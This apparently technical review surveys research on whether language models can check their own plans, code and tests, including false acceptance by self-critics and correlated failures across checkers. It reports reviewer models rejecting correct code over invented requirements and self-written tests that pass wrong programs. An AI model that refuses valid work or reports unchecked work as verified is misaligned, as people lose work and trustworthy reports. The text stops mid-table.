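| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this happened because GPT-4 rejected 96% and 97% of the correct answers it judged. The loop discarded these answers and, when it ran out of rounds, returned a later and usually worse one. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of valid plans, and the loop helped somewhat.

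GPT-4's explanations were poor too. In graph colouring, it based objections on connections that did not exist, and in the planning problems it was often wrong about whether a precondition held. It sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it as wrong.

The researchers conclude from the last two rows that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and little from the critique. That fits three of the domains but not Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of problems when the feedback named the first error, 15 points more than with 25 fresh guesses. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference on 50 Blocksworld problems, with 74% solved when VAL returned only a verdict and 86% when it also named the first error. Detailed feedback seems to help when the model is competent enough in the domain to act on it. Fresh guesses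 take less compute per round, however, because the prompt does not grow with each failure.

### The case for leaving the verdict to outside critics

In *Position* (2024), the same research group, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, turned these findings into a general design called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes plans, and a set of external critics accepts or rejects them.

1. Language models can't plan reliably on their own. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in the group's tests worked, and changing the names of actions and objects lowered the rate further, although the logic stayed the same.
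2. They can't reliably check plans either. Optimists reason that checking is computationally easier than planning. The researchers reply that this is irrelevant if a model answers by approximate recall of its training data, because it is then running no checking procedure at all.
3. They do hold rough knowledge of a vast number of domains, which makes them good at suggesting candidates. They are also good at converting a plan from one format to another.
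4. For hard constraints, such as the order of actions, timing and resources, sound critics like VAL exist or can be built. A language model may still judge softer qualities, such as style.
5. If the system returns only plans that every hard critic accepts, each returned plan is correct according to the descriptions that those critics use. The quality of the generator affects only how many problems get solved.

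The conclusion follows from the soundness of the critics, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' claims about what models can't do and would hold even if models planned and checked quite well. This matters because those claims describe the systems of 2023 and 2024 and have become outdated much faster than the design.

Obtaining the critics is harder. The researchers propose that an expert build the PDDL description with a model's help, once for each domain, and that users fill in missing requirements once for each problem. They keep people out of the individual rounds, partly because a person who knows the answer can unknowingly steer the model towards it. With VAL as the critic, their loop reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a package-delivery domain, within 15 rounds. It reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely produced a plan worth checking.

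### A better set of instructions for the critic

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind disputed the claim that models can't usefully criticise their own plans in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, chiefly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their loop resembles Self-Refine. It keeps all failed plans and critiques in the prompt and stops when the model accepts its own plan. After ten rounds of revision, it returns the last plan even if the model rejected it.

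The difference is in the critic's prompt, which contains the PDDL domain and has the model in effect carry out VAL's procedure itself. The model must take every action in turn, look up and test its preconditions, and write out the resulting state. It then gives one of three verdicts: correct, wrong, or goal not reached.

The researchers compared this with an "oracle" version of the loop, in which VAL gave the verdicts. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved.

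| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid (a robot finding keys in a maze of rooms) | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |

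Having the model judge each plan five times and take a majority vote raised the first result from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the oracle's 91.5%. On a separate set with up to seven blocks, five votes raised the result from 79.7% to 84.6% and more than doubled the number of model calls. Two votes did almost as well, at 84.5%. A tie counted as a rejection, so both votes had to approve the plan, which makes a false acceptance less likely.

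Even the oracle version solved fewer than 40% of the hard Logistics problems. Most of the remaining failures come from the generator, so a better critic would not fix them.

### How many approved plans were still wrong?

Bohnet and colleagues found that the model's most frequent error was false acceptance, or approving an invalid plan, and that it very rarely rejected a valid one. Their results allow a rough estimate of how many approved plans were wrong. With three to seven blocks, 20.5% of the plans that the loop returned were invalid. The oracle version failed on 7.3% of problems, so the critic may have correctly refused every plan on up to about 7% of problems. False acceptance therefore probably accounts for at least 13 of the 20.5 percentage points, which would make roughly 14–21% of approved plans wrong. The same reasoning gives about 2–11% for three to five blocks with five votes.

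Both estimates are far below the 41% in the first GPT-4 study, but still far too high for an unsupervised procedure in a plant. They come from a toy domain with at most seven blocks.

One of the researchers' traces shows how such a critic can go wrong. Gemini took four attempts to build a small tower, and when it checked the fourth, it listed block b3 as both clear and not clear. Its verdict was still right, because no later action depended on b3 being clear. VAL's list of facts can't contain such a contradiction. The approved plan also ended by lifting a block and putting it straight back, which is pointless but valid, so VAL would accept it too.

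### Why the two groups disagree

Much of the disagreement is due to the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's instructions, one after another, and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks.

| Instructions to the critic | Solved at first attempt | Solved at the end | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
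| Without the PDDL domain | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three numbered steps | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asked the model to reason step by step, but self-critique gained almost nothing. The falling number of calls shows that the critic was approving plans early. Each round takes two calls, so a loop that averages 3.4 calls stops, on average, before the end of its second round. Valmeekam and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they gave GPT-4 the rules without specifying how to judge a plan.

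The benefit of self-critique also depends on how the problem is written. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less than one point on problems written in English with the prompt templates from the earlier research, but 26 points on problems written in PDDL with step-by-step reasoning. The benefit also varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the small open model Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

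The groups also judge success differently. Bohnet and colleagues ask whether self-critique helps a model solve more problems, and it clearly does. Their opponents care more about whether an approved plan can be trusted. Both can be right, because the same loop can solve more problems and still approve plans that can't be trusted. For a safety-relevant plan, whether the approval can be trusted matters more.

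Theory suggests that writing out each state should help. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. The transformers they studied must give a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Such networks are good at counting, which is enough to check some plans. For example, if a valve starts closed and every "open" or "close" command changes its state, the valve is open whenever the plan has opened it once more than it has closed it. On many plants, though, an "open" command sent to an open valve does nothing. Counting then gives wrong answers, and the checker has to find the last command that changed the valve.

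Under an idealised model of training, the researchers prove that transformers can learn the first kind of checking from short plans and apply it to longer ones. They also prove that this can't be expected in some domains of the second kind. They trained small networks on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200, and the results matched the predictions. The proofs don't cover models that reason in writing. A critic that writes down the state after every action only has to consult its latest entry, which may be why the instruction to do this made such a difference.

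### Models that plan as well as planning software

The models in this dispute are now old, and newer ones are much better at generating plans. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The paper's revised results include models from 2026. Some problems had hundreds of blocks, while the usual tests have at most five. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. Obfuscated problems, in which random strings replace all the names, are equivalent to the originals for a conventional planner.

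| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This refutes the claim that language models can't plan. Approximate recall explains little of Gemini's result, since Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were removed. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved just seven fewer. Its performance was uneven, however: it solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

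Other recent results are much worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports on four models that failed in most cases on problems needing 2 to 30 actions. The most common fault was an action whose preconditions were not met. Agents that could have inspected the state before acting did not, and they rarely recognised that a problem was impossible. The most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. Performance depended mainly on the underlying model, which may explain much of the contrast with Gemini.

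### Do better planners still need a checker?

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of these failures were invalid plans and how many were missing plans, but they checked every plan with the validator VAL and discarded any that failed. Without VAL, a user would have had no reliable way to tell valid plans from invalid ones. A conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so its failures are obvious.

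A weak checker does less harm when the generator is better. With GPT-4's error rates as a checker on Blocksworld, the formula for wrong accepted artefacts implies that about 25% of approved plans are wrong when the generator is right 40% of the time. That share falls to 9% at Gemini's 68% accuracy, and would be about 1% at 95%.

That calculation assumes that the checker keeps catching the same share of errors. A stronger generator probably makes errors that are harder to catch, especially if the same model does the checking. If the checker missed 80% of the errors of a generator that is right 95% of the time, 4.7% of approved plans would be wrong, barely below the 5% without a check.

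Longer plans are also harder for a language model to check. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. A critic that traced each step with 99.9% accuracy would have an 18% chance of tracing all of them correctly. No engineer could review such a plan by eye, but a validator can check it easily.

It is unclear how well the newest models can find errors in plans, because recent research has measured their planning far more than their checking. ACPBench-Hard, a set of planning exercises, includes 130 questions on plan validation, but *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applied it to open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The closest figures for a frontier model come from VerifierBench, where GPT-6 Astra wrote checking programs instead of judging plans itself. The 2023 error rates therefore may not hold for current models, and a model that plans well may still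 miss its own mistakes.

Researchers have also found other uses for formal checks. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using VAL's result as a reward during training. This may produce a better planner, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plan the model writes later is valid. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), the model writes a planning program and a proof that the program solves every problem in its domain, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. One successful check then covers every plan the program produces for that domain.

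When a PDDL description of the task exists, there is little reason to rely on a model to decide whether a plan is valid, since running VAL takes very little time or compute. Many plant procedures exist only as prose. For those, an action-by-action critique by a model is useful, but engineers would need to measure its false-acceptance rate on their own procedures, using plans with known faults, preferably ones the model itself produced.

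## Why do models miss errors in their own code, tests and reviews?

Most code has no equivalent of VAL, the plan validator, so in many loops the model reviews its own program or writes the tests for it. A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge needed for the right answer. It can also have that knowledge and still overlook the error in its own work. Missing knowledge has to come from outside the model, but changing the prompt may be enough for the model to catch an error it overlooked.

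### What happens when a model rechecks its answer

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. They ran up to two rounds of this on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had no outside help.

| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
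|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

When asked to look for problems in its mathematics answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of them. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sounded relevant, and the request to look for problems pushed the model towards them.

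Earlier studies that reported gains used the answer key (the "oracle labels") to decide when the model should stop revising its answer. With the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing could produce most of that rise. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

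Some other gains from revision came from a vague first prompt. Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. Their first prompt did not clearly say that it must use all of them, but the later feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts before revision and 75.1% after. If a critique keeps raising the same requirement, an engineer should therefore add it to the specification.

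These models date from 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer even if the model made and corrected a mistake along the way. An experiment with planted errors suggests how much this training matters.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook errors that they know how to correct. It placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The tasks ranged from trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 with a planted answer of 3, to multi-step mathematics.

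Tsui's measure, the *blind spot*, compares accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears to be its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 20% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

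Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models did have the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

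Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors, and some corrected them slightly more often than errors from a user. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from an error planted in its own reply 57% of the time, and adding "Wait" after the error raised this to 90%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered 91% of the time without "Wait".

Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models overlook errors in real use. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Presenting a draft as someone else's work would therefore help models catch few of the errors they leave uncorrected. The models may not have known how to correct the rest.

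### Does a fresh session help?

Pasting a draft into a new session is a simple way to make it look like someone else's. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 artefacts, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Song compared four kinds of review, running each three times on every artefact.

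| Review | Reported problems that were planted errors | Planted errors found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artefact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 is high only if a review finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. A review in a new session had a clearly higher F1 than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, where a small p means chance is an unlikely explanation). The new-session review did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26).

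Song's first version claimed a clear win over all three alternatives. While checking the records, Song noticed that most of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run because the findings might not have been the model's real output. Without it, the advantage over a single review was no longer significant. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, which could have affected both the reviews and the automatic scoring.

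A new session is easy to start and seems better for a second review than the old one. But each of the four methods found less than 30% of the planted errors, at least according to Song's automatic matching.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

If two reviewers each missed 10% of faulty programs, and their misses were independent, adding the second would greatly reduce the number of errors missed. The second reviewer would miss only 10% of the faulty programs that got past the first, so 1% of all faulty programs would pass both.

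Now suppose that some faults are harder to spot than others. Of 1,000 faulty programs, 100 contain a subtle fault that each checker misses 55% of the time, and 900 contain a plain fault that each misses 5% of the time. Each checker still misses 55 + 45 = 100 programs, or 10%. But both miss about 30 of the subtle faults and 2 of the plain ones, so the pair lets through 3.25% of faulty programs, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a third checker of the same kind would still leave about 17 of the 1,000 faulty programs undetected, compared with one under independence.

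The checkers in this example never communicate. Their misses coincide because both find the same faults hard. If m is the miss rate for a particular fault, then:

chance that both miss = (average m)² + variance of m across faults

In this example, the chance that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325. In the extreme case, both checkers always miss the same tenth of the faults and always catch the rest. The variance is then 0.09, so the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to this extreme than two different models, because they learned from the same data.

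### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

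Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with models instead of students. They had 23 models, run in five agent systems, each write the program in three languages, for a total of 69 attempts. They then ran the 48 versions that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random cases, and 27 never failed. At least two versions failed on the same case 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently.

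Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failed cases from 387 for single versions to 131. One very bad version accounted for 218 of the 387, so most of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove a fault that two of the three versions shared. About 68% of the trios never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 cases on average, so voting gave them almost no protection from the shared fault.

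Most of the failing versions made the same geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so they must find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and several agent systems.

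Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. They describe faults in nine of the program's 15 launch conditions and trace only two of the nine to ambiguous wording. The circle mistake affects another two. That part of the task was difficult, but they do not show that its wording was unclear. Rewriting the specification would probably have removed only some of the shared faults.

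Shared errors also appear when the specification is precise. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarding programs that failed three basic tests. Of the pairs compared, 66% failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did so on edge cases. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

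The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They checked whether points on a grid were connected by using overall quantities such as the grid's size, and ignored how the points were arranged. Programs with the same mistake can therefore fail different tests and appear to have different faults.

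Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which would write fewer faulty programs. That alone would not make the remaining faults independent.

### Tests that repeat the author's misreading

If the author of a program also writes its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the level sensor in the pump example reports a number from 0 to 10,000, but the model treats the reading as a percentage. Its program stops the pump when the reading falls below 20. Its test feeds in a reading of 15 and passes because the pump stops. In the plant, a tank that is 15% full gives a reading of 1,500, so the pump keeps running until the tank is almost empty.

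Of the MBPP programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 16.3% were wrong. Shinn and colleagues call this a "false positive" rate, but the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong programs that passed the tests) was much higher.

Their other results give a rough estimate of the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the model's own tests. About 80% of GPT-4's first drafts were right. Among programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 83.7% were right, compared with 59% of those that failed. If all these figures describe first drafts, about 85% of drafts must have passed to give an average of 80%. Out of every 100 drafts, 20 were wrong and about 14 of those passed, so the false-acceptance rate was roughly 70%. The same calculation for the HumanEval problems gives about 5%.

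The 59% figure also means that when an MBPP program failed its own tests, the tests were usually wrong. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful than a wrong program passing, because the model may recognise the faulty test and keep its code.

Even imperfect tests may be better than none. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full loop of tests and reflection. When it reflected on its code without tests, it solved 52%. Both results differ from the first attempt by only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

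### Reviewers that reject correct code

A model reviewer can also be too critical. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The models had to decide, without running each program, whether it met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table lists the false-rejection rate, then the false-acceptance rate, on HumanEval.

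| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

Asking the reviewing models for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict mostly made them stricter. They gave the verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it, but the request to describe and fix any fault seems to have made them more likely to report one. In the planning experiments, where detailed instructions improved self-critique, the model had to trace every action before it judged the plan.

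The models' reasons for rejecting correct code were often unfounded. In 48% of the 4,190 explained rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, the model had invented a requirement. Some of the remaining rejections may reflect a reasonable reading of a vague task, since the study counts the benchmark's own solution as correct.

The harm from rejecting correct programs depends on what happens after a rejection. If 60% of drafts are correct, Claude's rates for the shortest prompt imply that 2.2% of the programs it accepts are wrong. The longest prompt lowers this to 0.6% but raises the share of correct programs that Claude rejects from 26% to 36%. For an interlock, that would be a good trade if every rejection led to a fresh draft or a human review, but a worse one if the loop asked the model to "repair" correct programs, because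 a repair can introduce a fault. The bugs in the HumanEval set were planted, so the false-acceptance rates may be higher for errors that models make themselves.

Even when a model is right to reject a program, its explanation can mislead the next attempt. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but identified the type of bug in only 38–75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

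Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. If both passed and behaved alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the system overruled the rejection. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the false acceptance rate rose slightly for most models. However, the method relies on the benchmark's own tests, and an engineer who has good tests can run them before asking a model to review the code.

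### Changing the session, the model or the evidence

Starting a new session removes the conversation that produced the draft, but the same model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A different model may fill some of them. In the contest problems of Nogueira and colleagues, votes among different models achieved more of the possible gain than votes within one model. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% with five programs. Changing the prompt made little difference. However, no pair of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, so adding a weaker model can increase diversity without improving the result. These results are for writing programs, and the benefit for reviewing them may differ.

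Zietsman (2026) tested reviewers on rules that come from outside the code. He planted one bug in each of five functions, and each bug counted as an error only under a published convention in a particular industry. Four reviewers checked each function five times without a specification. The table shows how many times each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
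|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the fuel function, Zietsman had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule, even though each run was a new session. Gemini caught the swap every time, so changing the model helped. No reviewer caught the error in the diagnosis codes.

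Tests that Zietsman wrote from the conventions caught all five bugs. The comparison favors the tests because he knew where the bugs were, and five functions are too few to estimate a detection rate. But an accident in an earlier round also suggests that outside evidence helps. Zietsman had left comments in the code that stated the correct rules, which gave Claude something to compare the code with. After he replaced them with neutral comments, Claude missed a bug in an interest-rate calculation in all five runs.

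For the pump interlock, the missing evidence is the sensor's data sheet. A test based on the data sheet would feed the program a reading of 1,500 instead of 15 and show that the pump fails to stop. The same model could write that test if it took the sensor's range from the data sheet rather than from its own program.

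## Does feedback from tests, compilers and simulators work better than trying again?

After a draft fails a test, a loop can either sample a new draft from the same prompt or show the model the failed draft and the test's message. Both methods use the same test, so comparing them shows whether the draft and the message are worth including in the next prompt.

### What to compare a repair loop with

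Most studies of self-repair compare it with a single attempt, so they don't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying again. Suppose each fresh draft has a 40% chance of passing. Five independent drafts then have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance of including one that passes, without any feedback. A repair loop that reached 85% in five attempts would do worse than those five drafts, even though 85% is more than double the single-attempt rate. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget of model calls or tokens.

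Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, also borrowed the placebo from medicine. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B) wrote programs for 378 short Python tasks. Each failed task then got up to eight retries under each of four conditions:

- **Resampling:** the original prompt, with nothing added.
- **Placebo:** the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
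- **Feedback:** the failed program, the failing input, and the expected and observed values.
- **Reflection:** the same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The difference between resampling and placebo is the effect of rereading the failed program, and the difference between placebo and feedback is the effect of the test output.

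| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Feedback | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

With the 1.5B model, feedback scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than resampling. With the 7B model, the four conditions were statistically tied. The test output never did measurably better than the placebo. Resampling also used the fewest output tokens for every model. At 1.5B it used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for feedback and 345,000 for reflection.

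The same tests determined when to stop and how the result was scored, so an incorrect result that passed them would have counted as a success in these figures. If an engineer's tests don't cover the full requirement, true success rates should be lower in all four conditions.

### Anchoring to a failed draft

Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying a different approach. To measure this, Verma compared the text of each attempt with the previous one. When the model could see its failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Reflection reduced the similarity somewhat and solved at least as many tasks as any other condition that showed the old program.

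Several checks support this explanation. Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no detectable difference, so a longer prompt alone does not account for the harm. The 1.5B model gave almost the same results at full numerical precision as it did when compressed. DeepSeek-Coder models, which come from another family, also did worse with the placebo than with resampling, by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B.

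The penalty for seeing the failed program was smaller for models with better first attempts. Verma attributes this to a stronger model's failed draft being a better starting point. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer failures on which to lose points. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty was 14–18% in the four weakest of the six set-ups, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty still falls by this measure, but the evidence comes from only two models.

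An experiment on harder tasks found more value in the test output, but no advantage over resampling. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters four more attempts at each of 290 cases they had already failed eight times. A successful program had to pass hidden tests as well as the visible ones. Showing only the failed program solved 8 cases, and adding generic hints solved 11. Adding facts from the test run solved 26, the same number as resampling. The facts seem to have offset the harm of showing the failed program but given no further benefit. Even their lead over generic hints is uncertain, because it reversed in a small separate sample.

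### Do stronger models make better use of errors?

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five rounds of repair with five independent samples on the 164 HumanEval problems, using larger models.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
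| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair solved at least as many problems as resampling with the three stronger models. It used 11–54% fewer tokens across the models, but the 11% saving was with the 8B model, which solved more problems with resampling.

The case for repair is weaker than the table suggests. Repair ran at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next token, while resampling ran at 0.8, which makes the output more random. The gap may therefore reflect the temperature as well as the feedback. The gap is also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair, a difference of 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the 3-point range in its first-attempt scores (81.1% to 84.1%) across three runs with the same initial prompt.

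The token comparison also favours repair, because repair stopped at the first success, whereas Arimbur drew five samples for every problem, apparently even when the first one passed. For the 70B model, one sample of every problem took about 46,000 tokens. If four fifths of first samples passed, roughly as in the repair runs, resampling that stopped at the first success would have used at most about 83,000 tokens, fewer than repair did.

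Repair rates depended heavily on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. Unlike an undefined-name error, a wrong answer doesn't identify the fault. Most faults that matter in an interlock produce wrong answers, since a program that doesn't compile never reaches the plant. Asking the models for the cause of an error before the fix also seemed to help. With the 70B model, it increased the gain from two rounds of repair to 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 otherwise, although some of the difference may be variation between runs.

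The quality of the diagnosis also matters. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open models try to solve problems and comment on one another's failed attempts. On programming-contest problems, models solved 52.8% within ten attempts when they could see their earlier attempts but got no comments. Their own comments raised this to 57.0%, and comments from the best commenter for each model raised it to 68.7%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best commenters from the results. The gap still suggests that a diagnosis helps most when it contains something the model could not have worked out alone.

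The gain depended more on which model received the comments than on which model wrote them. A model with better first attempts did not always gain more. On three of the four sets of problems, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B but usually gained much less and finished behind it.

### Advice without the failed program

A loop can also give the model feedback without showing it the failed draft. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote Python programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After each failure, a rule-based program assigned one of 14 labels and looked up fixed advice for it, such as "call the lift function after the grasp". The simulator then reset the scene, and the model wrote a new program. The table shows how many of the same 252 failures each method recovered within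 five retries.

| What the model received | Recovered |
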